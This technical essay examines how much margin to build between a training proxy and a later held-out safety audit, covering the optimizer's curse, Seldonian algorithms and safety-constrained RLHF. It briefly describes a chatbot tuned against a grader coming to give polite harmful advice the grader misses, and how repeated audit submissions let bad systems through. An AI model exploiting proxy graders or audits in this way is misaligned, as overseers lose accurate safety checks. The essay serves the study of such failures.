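# How much margin to add to a training proxy so that the result passes a later audit

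## Proxies, audits and margins

Machine-learning developers often cannot train a system directly on the property they care about, such as the harm it will do in use. Instead, they train it on a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure or model that stands in for that property. Before release, a careful developer accepts or rejects the system based on an *audit*, a check that uses data or a method that training did not use. Training tends to produce results that look better on the proxy than they are, so designers often hold training to a stricter standard than the audit will apply. The difference between the two standards is the *margin*. Engineers have long built margins into bridges and aircraft as safety factors, and the Seldonian algorithms, a family of learning methods, double the width of a confidence interval during training for much the same reason.

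Suppose a company wants to replace its customer-service chatbot with a new one that gives harmful answers to at most 5% of a certain class of risky questions. The company has 2,000 such questions for testing. Its engineers use the first 1,000 to tune the chatbot, trying version after version, and reserve the other 1,000 for the audit. If the new chatbot fails the audit, the company keeps the old one, which is its *fallback*. The engineers must decide what harm rate to aim for on the first 1,000 questions. If they aim for just under 5%, the chatbot will almost certainly fail, partly because the audit has to allow for uncertainty in its own estimate, and partly because the rate measured during tuning will be lower than the true rate.

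### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named that second problem. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the option with the highest estimate also selects the highest of the three errors, which averages 0.85. The decision-maker therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

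The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. Tables of the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, such as those in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, give 1.54 for K = 10 and 2.51 for K = 100. For larger K, the formula (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives 3.24 for K = 1,000. Multiplying these values by the standard deviation of the error converts them to the units of the measurement. If a chatbot's true harm rate is 5%, the rate measured on 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Among ten versions, all truly at 5% and with independent errors, the best will therefore show about 3.9%, and among a thousand the best will show about 2.8%.

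Real candidates are rarely equally good, and their errors are rarely independent. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out what each of these facts does to the bias. An error that all candidates share (an easy batch of questions, say) lifts every score alike. It has no influence on which candidate wins, and on a fresh set of questions it averages to zero. What remains is the error peculiar to each candidate, with standard deviation e. If the candidates' true values also differ, with standard deviation s, then the winner's estimate is too good on average by

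κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum from the tables. With s = 0 this is the simple case above. With s equal to e the bias falls by about 30%, because the winner now owes part of its lead to merit.

Expected disappointment falls more slowly than people once thought as the options' true values move apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed the three-option example and found an expected disappointment of 0.54 at a separation of one standard deviation, where the original paper had printed 0.22. At two standard deviations it is still 0.21, even though the decision-maker picks the right option 92% of the time.

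Hu and Tang also measured the curse in practice. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions over many generations, four rewrites at a time, adopting a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The formula assumes a fresh set for every decision, but these loops reused one set throughout, so it applies only to changes adopted in the first generation. For those changes, a version of the formula adjusted for the loop's acceptance rule predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points at 16 items, close to the 9.1 observed, though it was off by several points in individual settings.

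### What the audit guarantees

Audits are noisy too, and auditors usually handle this with a one-sided *confidence bound*, a limit computed from the data so that the true value falls within it with a stated probability. For the chatbot, the auditor would compute a 95% upper bound on the harm rate and pass the system only if the bound is below 5%. With 1,000 questions, the chatbot passes if it gives 38 or fewer harmful answers. A chatbot whose true harm rate is exactly 5% would pass about 4% of the time.

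When the quantity is an average, the bound is typically the estimate plus a multiple of its standard error. The multiple is 1.64 for 95% confidence and normal errors, and larger when the auditor must estimate the size of the error from a few samples. JCGM (2012), the international guide on measurement uncertainty in pass-or-fail testing, gives a worked example of a laboratory that screens animal products for a steroid. The laboratory estimates the spread of its measurements from ten trial samples, so the multiple is 1.83. It treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 micrograms per litre, against a threshold of 2.00.

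The same guide calls it a *false acceptance* when an audit passes an item that violates the requirement, and a *false rejection* when it fails one that meets it. If the inspector compares the measured value directly with the limit, either error can have a probability of up to 50% for an item measured right at the limit. Moving the acceptance limit inward by twice the standard uncertainty reduces the probability of false acceptance to at most 2.3%, if errors are normally distributed, but makes false rejection more common. Lowering either risk raises the other for a given measuring instrument and production process.

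That inward shift, which metrologists call a guard band, is part of the audit. The margin is added on top of it during training. The engineers choose a chatbot before anyone opens the locked set of questions, so nothing in the set can influence their choice. If the chatbot's true rate exceeds 5%, it therefore passes with a probability of at most 5%, however many versions they tried. Because the audit already limits false acceptance in this way, the margin mainly changes how often a candidate passes.

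The guarantee covers only a single submission. A company that submits twenty bad chatbots, each to a fresh set of questions, has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one past the audit. If it reuses the same questions, the calculation no longer holds, because the later chatbots are not independent of those questions. Hu and Tang make the same point about significance tests inside a self-improvement loop.

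The guarantee also limits how often bad candidates pass, but not the share of passing candidates that are bad. If a developer submits only bad candidates, every release will be a false acceptance. A margin therefore has some effect on safety too, because it improves the candidates that reach the audit. JCGM notes that wrong decisions are more likely when a process produces items close to the limit. Optimization tends to produce such candidates whenever reducing harm also reduces usefulness.

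### Choosing the margin

A designer who has one attempt at the audit can choose the margin m that maximizes

P(pass | m) × V(m) + (1 − P(pass | m)) × V(fallback).

P(pass | m) is the probability that a system trained with margin m passes. It depends on how optimistic the training estimate is and on how much data the audit has. V(m) is the usefulness of that system once released. It normally falls as m grows, because a stricter standard rules out some of the more useful systems. V(fallback) is the value of whatever the designer uses after a rejection. There is no separate term for the harm from a false acceptance. The audit caps the probability of a false acceptance, and a designer who also wants to count the harm can subtract its expected value from V(m).

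Invented numbers for the chatbot illustrate how the terms interact. With no margin, the engineers tune the chatbot until it would just pass the audit's test on the first thousand questions, with 38 harmful answers, or 3.8%. Suppose the optimizer's curse makes that figure one percentage point too low, roughly the effect of picking the best of ten. Each percentage point of margin lowers the true harm rate by one percentage point and usefulness by 10 units out of 100. The old chatbot's usefulness is 60.

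| Margin (points) | True harm rate | Chance of passing | Usefulness if released | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 8% | 100 | 63 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 54% | 90 | 76 |
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 84% | 85 | 81 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 97% | 80 | 79 |
| 3 | 1.8% | over 99% | 70 | 70 |

With no margin, the chatbot is within the limit, but the audit falsely rejects it 92% of the time, leaving the company with little more than the chatbot it already had. With a three-point margin, the chatbot almost certainly passes, but the company gives up 30 units of usefulness, mostly for more safety than the audit requires. The best margin is about 1.6 points.

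The best margin depends heavily on the fallback. If the old chatbot were worth 90, a rejection would do little harm, and the best margin would drop to about half a point. If there were no old chatbot and a rejection left the company with nothing, the best margin would rise to about two points.

Hu and Tang derive a threshold for a related decision, whether a self-improvement loop should adopt a change. When errors are independent, the best rule for a single step is to adopt the top-scoring change only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of the proposed changes, e is the size of the noise, and s is the size of the real differences between changes. If the average proposal makes things worse by 2 points, a change has to show a gain of more than 2 points when noise and real differences are equally large, and more than 8 points when the noise is twice as large.

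The experiments show losses from both too little margin and too much. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' queries, loops that adopted any apparent improvement on 16 items had a reported gain of 12.5 points but ended 0.6 points below where they started. On TREC, a question-sorting test, loops that required statistical significance gained 7 to 12 points less than loops with no threshold. Over whole runs, the calibrated threshold did no better than no threshold, so a rule that is optimal for a single decision may be a poor guide to a long series of them.

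### Sampling error and proxy error

So far the only error in the tuning figure has been *sampling error*, the difference between an average over a finite sample and the true average of the same measure. More questions shrink it, and fresh questions remove the bias that selection adds. *Proxy error* is the difference between the proxy and the property that matters, and more data does not reduce it. Suppose the software that grades the chatbot's answers misses harmful advice when the tone is polite. A chatbot tuned against that grader may come to give more polite harmful advice. An audit that uses the same grader will pass the chatbot, however many fresh questions it includes.

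*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no noise. The size of a treatment, t, ranges from 0 to 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak at t₀, just below 1, then drops to zero at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. For t₀ = 0.99 the fit is excellent, with a mean squared error of about 0.3% of the squared peak benefit. But the line keeps rising past t₀, so the analyst picks t = 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data and fitting a second model to check the first doesn't reveal the error, because the second line is identical.

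The problem also arises outside toy cases. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could do better than chance. Judging the assignments with a predictive model, a standard method in the literature, still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 *Management Science* papers they reviewed, 53 evaluated their decisions with a model in broadly this way. Where past decisions were random, Bastani and colleagues prefer an audit that uses real outcomes from the cases in which the new policy would have made the same choice as the old one. For the chatbot, the equivalent would be having people read the answers.

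Goodhart's law is the usual name for what happens when someone optimizes a proxy. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which matter most here. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. The optimizer's curse is this mechanism with sampling error as the noise. The noise can also be proxy error. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get players less able than their height suggests, even if the coach measures height accurately. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to beat, because one can use Bayesian reasoning to discount a high score by the right amount.

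The extremal kind comes only from proxy error. Optimization pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, much as the analyst's straight line led to t = 1. A margin can cover proxy error if the designer knows how large the error gets. If the grader reliably catches at least four in five harmful answers, requiring that it flag no more than 4% of all answers keeps the true rate of harmful answers within 5%. But the engineers will have measured that catch rate on ordinary answers, and tuning favours versions whose harmful answers the grader misses.

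The effect of a larger margin depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the gap follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. When the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the candidates that score highest on the proxy. A larger margin, which demands a higher proxy score, would then tend to select a worse system.

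## Doubling the confidence interval in Seldonian algorithms

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) introduced Seldonian algorithms, and an article in *Science* followed in 2019. They are named after Hari Seldon, who forecasts the future in probabilities in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Like a standard learning algorithm, a Seldonian algorithm looks for the solution that performs best, but it must also keep the probability of returning a badly behaved solution below a limit, and it can return no solution. During training, it allows for twice as much uncertainty as the audit does.

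The user defines bad behaviour with a function g, which is positive when a solution violates the requirement, and chooses a tolerated probability δ. If D is the data and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns, the algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the chatbot, g would be the harm rate minus 5%. In one example from Thomas and colleagues, a model predicts applicants' university grades from their entrance exams, and g is the gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women, minus a tolerance of 0.05 grade points. The user needs to know how to estimate g from data, but not its value for any particular model.

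### How the algorithm works

UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, builds a basic version in four steps.

1. Split the data into candidate data, D1, and safety data, D2.
2. Using only D1, search for the best-performing solution among those expected to pass the test in step 3. This solution is the candidate.
3. Using only D2, compute an upper confidence bound on g for the candidate.
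4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the user can keep the existing system.

Step 3 is the audit. Its bound is

mean(D2) + t × sd(D2) / √n₂,

where the mean and standard deviation describe the individual estimates of g for the candidate, n₂ is the number of records in D2, and t is the multiple from Student's t-distribution, about 1.65 for δ = 5% and a large sample.

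Step 2 has to forecast that bound without touching D2. It admits only solutions for which

mean(D1) + 2 × t × sd(D1) / √n₂ ≤ 0.

The mean and the spread come from D1, but the sample size is that of D2 because the forecast is about a test on D2. The 2 is the inflation factor. The UMass tutorial explains that without it the search tends to be overconfident when performance and the requirement conflict, probably because the candidate overfits D1. The tutorial calls the doubling "a hack" and gives no derivation.

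The pseudocode for RobinHood, a 2019 Seldonian algorithm for decisions such as loan approvals, also multiplies the interval by 2 during candidate selection, but not during the safety test. Thomas and colleagues use 2 in their general algorithm as well. Another of their versions uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known range, and its forecast multiplies the allowance by only √2, or about 1.41. This smaller factor can still add a larger margin because Hoeffding's allowance is already wide. For a harm rate near 5%, the allowance is about 5.6 standard errors, so increasing it by 41% adds 2.3 standard errors, compared with 1.6 from doubling the t-based interval.

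UMass' *Candidate Selection* shows how the doubled bound affects the search. Any solution whose forecast bound is above zero scores −100,000 minus the amount by which the bound exceeds zero. The optimizer therefore moves toward solutions that are predicted to pass and then, among those, toward better performance. When performance and the requirement conflict, it tends to stop where the doubled bound is zero.

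### Why the guarantee holds without the factor

The inflation factor does not affect the safety guarantee. Like the chatbot's locked questions, D2 is kept out of the search, so a bad candidate passes with probability at most δ whether the factor is 2, 1 or 0. The factor changes only how often the user gets a solution. As Thomas and colleagues note, an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also be Seldonian.

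A simulation in *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a separate test can reduce harmful policy changes. The simulated treatment makes everyone slightly worse off, so the best policy is to treat nobody, but noise in the data hides the effect. Picking the policy with the highest estimated gain led to a harmful change more than 80% of the time. With a test on held-out data, the rate of harmful changes stayed within the chosen limit for every limit tried, from 1% to 20%.

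The guarantee is only approximate when the bound uses the t-distribution, because that bound assumes that the average of the estimates is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with such approximate guarantees "quasi-Seldonian". Like any audit's guarantee, this one covers a single submission.

The guarantee also covers only the g the user wrote down. Thomas and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts every male applicant will graduate, whether or not he would, and predicts correctly for every woman. The model fails badly if g compares men's and women's average prediction errors across all applicants, but it is perfect if g compares errors only among applicants who would graduate, a common definition of fairness called equality of opportunity. An audit using the second definition would pass the model however large the inflation factor. The factor is a margin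 against sampling error, so a solution can meet it in full and still violate the property the user cares about.

### What doubling buys

A rough calculation shows how the inflation factor c affects the chance of passing. Let s be the standard error of the candidate's estimate on D2, s₁ its standard error on D1, and z the normal multiple (1.645 at 95% confidence). Let b be the selection bias, the average amount by which the optimizer's curse makes g look better on D1 than it is.

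If the requirement is binding, the search stops where the estimate on D1 equals −czs. The true value of g is then about −czs + b, give or take s₁. This step assumes a flat prior, meaning that before anyone saw the data, no value of g near the limit was more likely than any other. The candidate passes if its estimate on D2, which has an independent error of size s, is −zs or lower. The two errors combine to √(s² + s₁²), so

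P(pass) ≈ Φ(((c − 1)zs − b) / √(s² + s₁²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The table gives the result at 95% confidence. A 40/60 split puts 40% of the data in D1.

| Inflation factor | Exact estimate on D1, no bias | 40/60 split, no bias | 40/60 split, b = s | 20/80 split, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 66% | 77% |
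| 3 | over 99% | 98% | 93% | 93% |

Without inflating the confidence interval, a candidate that only just meets the constraint during training has at best an even chance of passing the safety test. Doubling the interval would raise that chance to 95% if the estimate on D1 were exact, but a modest selection bias lowers it to about two in three.

Solving the formula for c gives the factor needed for a 95% chance:

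c = 1 + 1/√f + b/(zs),

where f is the share of the data in D1. With no bias, a 40/60 split needs a factor of 2.6 and a 20/80 split needs 3.2. A bias of one standard error adds another 0.6. A factor of 2 would be enough only if nearly all the data were in D1 and the optimizer's curse had no effect.

For the chatbot, with 1,000 questions each for tuning and the audit, doubling the interval lowers the target harm rate from about 4.0% to about 3.2%. That margin of 0.8 points is half the 1.6 points that worked best in the invented example, where selection made the measured harm rate one percentage point too low.

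A fixed factor also gives different chances of passing for different requirements. Doubling the interval adds z standard errors, and z grows with the confidence level. With a 40/60 split and no bias, the chance of passing is therefore 79% for an audit at 90% confidence and 93% for one at 99%. If a solution has to meet three binding requirements with independent errors, an 85% chance of meeting each one gives a 62% chance of meeting all three.

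More data doesn't make a candidate at the edge more likely to pass, at least in this approximation, because the margin, the errors and the bias all shrink together as the sample grows. The proof that RobinHood eventually returns a solution almost every time avoids this problem by keeping the candidate's true value a small fixed distance below the limit, which a multiple of a shrinking interval can't do.

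The same calculation can help decide how to split the data. UMass' *Safety Test* puts 40% in D1, calls this "an arbitrary choice" and describes the best split as an open question. Thomas and colleagues put 20% in D1. A larger D1 gives a more accurate forecast, while a larger D2 shrinks the audit's allowance. For a 95% chance of passing, the candidate's true value must lie on average z(s + √(s² + s₁²)) below the limit. That distance is shortest when D1 holds about 38% of the data, close to the tutorial's choice. It is 9% longer with 20% in D1, and 2 to 3% longer with 50%. The calculation ignores that D1 is also used to find a solution that performs well, which favours a larger share.

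### The cost in data and accuracy

The margin is a multiple of the standard error, so it is largest when data are scarce. If even the safest achievable solution is only a small distance h below the limit, the search will rarely find an acceptable candidate until the margin czs is smaller than h. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the interval quadruples the safety data needed to get the margin below h.

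Thomas and colleagues used simulated job applicants to measure how much data Seldonian algorithms need. Two equally large groups had average aptitudes of 1 and −1, and each applicant's résumé score was their aptitude plus noise. Ordinary regression overrated the weaker group and underrated the stronger one, leaving a gap of 0.67 between their average errors that no amount of data would have closed. The Seldonian algorithms had to keep this gap to at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. The t-based algorithm needed about 1,500 records before it returned a solution more often than not, and it exceeded the limit in fewer than 5% of trials. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality never exceeded the limit, but it needed about 500,000 records.

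In this example, the best unconstrained line has a mean squared error of 0.67, the best line with a gap of 0.1 has an error of 0.91, and the best line with no gap has an error of 1.00. The requirement therefore adds 0.24 to the error, and the margin can add at most another 0.09, if it forces the gap to zero. The additional error from the margin disappears as the amount of data grows.

The loss was smaller with real data. Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overpredicted men's grades relative to women's, by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The Seldonian algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03, within its tolerance of 0.05, but its mean squared error was slightly higher. It returned a solution in all 43,303 runs. However, each run left out just one student, so the runs shared almost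 all their data and are weak evidence about how often the algorithm would succeed on a new dataset.

In *Seldonian Toolkit*, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues simulated house prices in two zip codes and required a model to be about equally accurate in both. Standard regression always violated this requirement and the Seldonian model never did. However, the Seldonian model was less accurate overall, and the algorithm returned no model until it had about 1,000 records. They chose the example to show this trade-off, and say that on real data Seldonian models are often as accurate as standard ones.

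None of these experiments compared a doubled interval with a single one. They evaluated only the whole procedure, so the effect of doubling remains untested.

### Estimating the chance of passing

Instead of using a fixed factor, a designer can estimate each candidate's chance of passing directly. Cho and colleagues do this for policies that treat everyone whose score is above some cutoff, such as sending an advertisement to the users most likely to respond. Their method, CSPI, uses 20% of the data to choose a cutoff and 80% to test whether it improves on the existing policy. It multiplies each cutoff's estimated improvement, τ, by its estimated chance of passing, Φ(τ/s − z), and tests the cutoff with the highest product.

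This is the expected-value rule for choosing a margin, with the fallback valued at zero because a rejection leaves the existing policy in place. Unlike a fixed factor, the rule allows a lower chance of passing in return for a large enough gain.

But CSPI's formula treats the estimate from the first 20% of the data as exact, setting both s₁ and b to zero. Where CSPI calculates a 95% chance of passing, the fuller formula gives 77%, even before accounting for selection bias. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated chances are too optimistic when the first sample is small. Including s₁ would be easy, but the bias is harder to estimate because it depends on how many cutoffs the search compares and how closely their errors are correlated.

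Their remedy, CSPI-MT, sends several cutoffs to the test. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass, then adds others with higher estimated gains as long as all of them still look likely to pass together. The test replaces z with a stricter multiple, found by simulating the correlated errors of the chosen cutoffs. Neighbouring cutoffs select nearly the same people for treatment, so their errors are similar and the multiple only has to be slightly stricter.

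At a 5% error limit, both versions of CSPI passed the test more than twice as often as an earlier t-test method on two simulated datasets, and about 50% more often on data from a French job-counselling trial. The earlier method chose its candidate by checking whether a rescaled confidence bound was above zero, much as Seldonian candidate selection does. But CSPI also used a more precise estimator of each policy's effect, and Cho and colleagues attribute much of the variation in the gains to how well that estimator worked. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gains came from the better selection rule.

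### Testing many candidates at a stricter level

If the list of candidates is short and fixed in advance, the designer can skip splitting the data and test every candidate on all of it. With l candidates, each test runs at level δ/l, which keeps the probability of accepting any bad candidate at or below δ. Thomas and colleagues used this approach to adjust insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. They used no inflation factor, because no separate audit followed the selection. In 200 trials, their algorithm never returned a treatment policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with three to six months of data.

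Correcting for the number of candidates can require a smaller margin than doubling the interval. For 100 candidates at 95% overall confidence, each estimate has to clear the limit by 3.29 standard errors, the same multiple as a doubled interval, but the standard error is smaller because the test uses all the data. With a 40/60 split, a doubled interval requires as large a margin as testing more than 4,000 candidates on the full dataset, and the candidate must still pass the audit afterwards. The comparison relies on the normal approximation far out in its tails, so it needs large samples.

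*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) combines a separate audit with a test corrected for trying many candidates. Its policies read medical images, produce a set of possible diagnoses and recommend an action. The audit requires that the set contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time, and that severe cases rarely receive a harmful recommendation, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma. To leave room for sampling error, the method gives candidates targets of 95%, 97.5% or 99% for the first requirement. The audit tests candidates with all three targets, and the method selects the least costly one that passes, so the designer doesn't have to commit to one margin.

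An audit of more candidates needs more cases. To show that at most 1% of severe COVID-19 cases receive a harmful recommendation, a single candidate with no observed errors would need 459 severe cases. The full family would need 1,233, again with no errors. Those figures imply that the family contains about 2,400 candidates, so testing 2,400 times as many candidates takes only 2.7 times as many cases. Li and Yu had 366 severe cases, too few for either audit. If the limit is raised to 5%, the full family needs 242, and one of its policies passed.

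### Selecting and testing on the same data

A split wastes data, since the search can't use D2 and the audit can't use D1. *SNPL* (safe noisy policy learning; Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids the split by limiting how much the selection can depend on any one record. It borrows from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing individuals' data. The method adds random noise to each policy's estimated confidence bound and to the threshold that the bound must exceed, then keeps a small number of policies whose noisy bounds exceed the noisy threshold. With enough noise, changing one record changes the probability of any particular selection by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number that the designer sets.

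A selection that barely depends on individual records can't overfit them much, so the final test needs only a modest correction. If ε = γ/√n for n records, the test must run at the stricter level

(α − d) × exp(−γ²/2 − γ√(ln(2/d)/2)),

where α is the permitted error rate and the designer can choose any d between 0 and α. With α = 10% and γ = 0.1, the values in the main experiment, the best d gives a level of about 8.1%. For a single test, that widens the interval from 1.28 standard errors to 1.40, equivalent to an inflation factor of about 1.09. The method must also correct for the number of policies that survive the noisy selection.

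In the experiment, Cho and colleagues chose among 2,949 policies for sending text messages to a technology company's users, aiming to raise user retention without increasing messaging costs by more than 50%. The noisy selection kept at most ten policies. If their errors were independent, covering both outcomes for all ten would take an allowance of about 2.65 standard errors, compared with 4.15 for a correction over all 2,949. SNPL found acceptable policies up to 300% more often than the alternatives, and its average gains were up to 150% larger. The alternatives included data splits that used 25%, 50% and 75% of the data for selection.

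SNPL never returned a policy that broke the requirements, although its guarantee allowed this 10% of the time, so it was more cautious than necessary on this data. It also has to work through a finite list of policies. A neural network's possible weights can't be listed this way, and HC-RLHF, a Seldonian method for language models, still splits its data and inflates the bound.

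## Fine-tuning language models to pass a safety test

HC-RLHF (high-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a Seldonian algorithm for language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model under a tightened safety constraint, then audit it on 4,000 prompts kept out of training. The original Seldonian algorithms multiply the audit's allowance for uncertainty by 2 during training. HC-RLHF multiplies it by roughly 24 or 48, depending on how one reads the paper.

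### Reward and cost models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The reward model's training loss usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then adjusts the language model, over many prompts, to produce answers that score well.

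A single score mixes helpfulness with safety, and the two conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore had annotators rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

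Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average. They maximize average reward while keeping average cost plus an adjustable offset d at or below zero. The offset can serve as a simple margin, since a designer who needs an average cost below zero can train for an average of at most −d.

Both methods also use KL regularization, which penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model's answer probabilities. The reward and cost models were trained on answers much like the starting model's, so they are least reliable on answers the starting model would rarely give. The penalty discourages such answers, which reduces the opportunity for proxy error but doesn't limit how large the error can get.

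### The training constraint

HC-RLHF maximizes the same regularized reward, but under a stricter constraint:

mean(C) + K × sd(C) ≤ τ.

C is the cost of an answer and τ is the highest average cost the user will tolerate. The multiplier K has two parts,

K = ρ₁ × t/√B + ρ₂ × t/√n_s,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch, n_s is the number in the audit, and t is the multiple from Student's t-distribution for the relevant sample size, about 1.3 when the tolerated failure probability δ is 10%. Chittepu and colleagues set ρ₁ to 4 and ρ₂ to 2.

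The second part is the doubled audit allowance from the earlier Seldonian algorithms. The first part is new. Because a language model changes with every batch, the optimizer can only estimate the current model's average cost from a small sample of the training data. Chittepu and colleagues also want to correct for the many versions of the model that are evaluated during training.

To enforce the constraint, training puts a price λ on violating it. The model maximizes

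reward − λ × (mean(C) + K × sd(C) − τ),

and λ rises while the constraint is broken and falls, though never below zero, while there is slack. This is the Lagrangian method, which Safe RLHF also uses. If reward and safety conflict, the process should settle where the constraint only just holds. In practice it may keep swinging from one side to the other. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the method satisfies the constraint only on average over the course of training, so the final model can end up over the limit. A margin has to cover that error as well as sampling error.

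### The size of the margin

With δ = 10% and 4,000 prompts, the audit's allowance is about 0.02 standard deviations of cost, and doubling it gives 0.04. The batch term is much larger, and its size depends on what counts as B.

Chittepu and colleagues define B as the batch size used at each optimization step. Each of their four graphics processors (GPUs) handled 16 prompts with two answers each, or 32 answers per GPU and 128 per step. B is therefore probably 128, but 32 is the only total they report, and they don't say which number they used in the formula. They estimated the mean and standard deviation from a larger sample of 1,024 costs, which pooled the last 256 from each GPU and covered the last eight steps.

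| Answers counted in B | Batch term | Doubled audit term | Training allowance | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (one GPU) | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 48 |
| 128 (four GPUs) | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 24 |
| 1,024 (pooled costs) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 10 |

The allowances are in standard deviations of cost. If B is 128, training has to bring the average cost 0.5 standard deviations below τ, but the audit requires it to be only 0.02 below. The margin is therefore 0.48.

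Sampling error alone would require a much smaller margin. By the approximation used earlier for Seldonian algorithms, a mean estimated from 1,024 answers needs a margin of about 0.08 standard deviations for a 95% chance of passing, or 0.10 if the two answers to each prompt always have the same cost. The rest must cover the optimizer's curse and λ failing to settle. The curse may be mild in this kind of training. On the first pass through the prompts, each batch is new to the model, so its average cost is an unbiased estimate for the model at that moment. The bias begins when training reuses prompts.

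The batch term also doesn't shrink with more audit data. With a million audit prompts instead of 4,000, the training allowance would fall only from 0.50 to 0.46. A candidate at the edge of the constraint would then pass almost every time, which a fixed multiple of the audit's allowance can't achieve. But any loss of helpfulness wouldn't shrink either. The margin also depends on the hardware, because training on sixteen GPUs at the same load per GPU would halve the batch term without changing the audit.

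### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with 1,000 training examples per run and τ = 0. All 30 candidates passed the audit, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the runs were independent, 30 without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 9.5%, barely enough to support the promised 10%. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent.

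The limit may also have been easy to meet. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every cost leaves the loss unchanged, and a cost of zero has no fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues dealt with this by adding terms to the loss that push answers labelled harmful above zero and answers labelled harmless below it. HC-RLHF leaves those terms out. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that a model with no safety training had an average cost of about zero under a cost model trained with the plain loss. If the cost model in the 30 trials was similar, the starting model was already close to meeting the limit.

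In a second experiment with stricter limits, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, running each method once with τ set to 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF stayed within all five limits. Safe RLHF stayed within the first three but failed at −9 and −12. Safe RLHF had no margin in these runs, so wherever the limit was binding, its average cost would have ended up near the limit and could easily have exceeded it. The runs suggest that some margin helps, but without a control in which Safe RLHF's offset d is set to give the same margin, they can't show that a confidence bound works better than subtracting a constant.

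The third set of results concerns quality. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, compared answers from the two methods on 100 prompts.

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

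### Was the margin free?

In the table, the models trained with a very large margin were both safer and more helpful, but something other than the margin must have contributed to the gain in helpfulness. Any model that satisfies HC-RLHF's constraint also satisfies Safe RLHF's at the same τ, so tightening the constraint can't raise the best achievable reward. Yet when both methods gave safe answers, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher on 70% of prompts for Llama3.2-3B and on 92% for Qwen2.5-3B.

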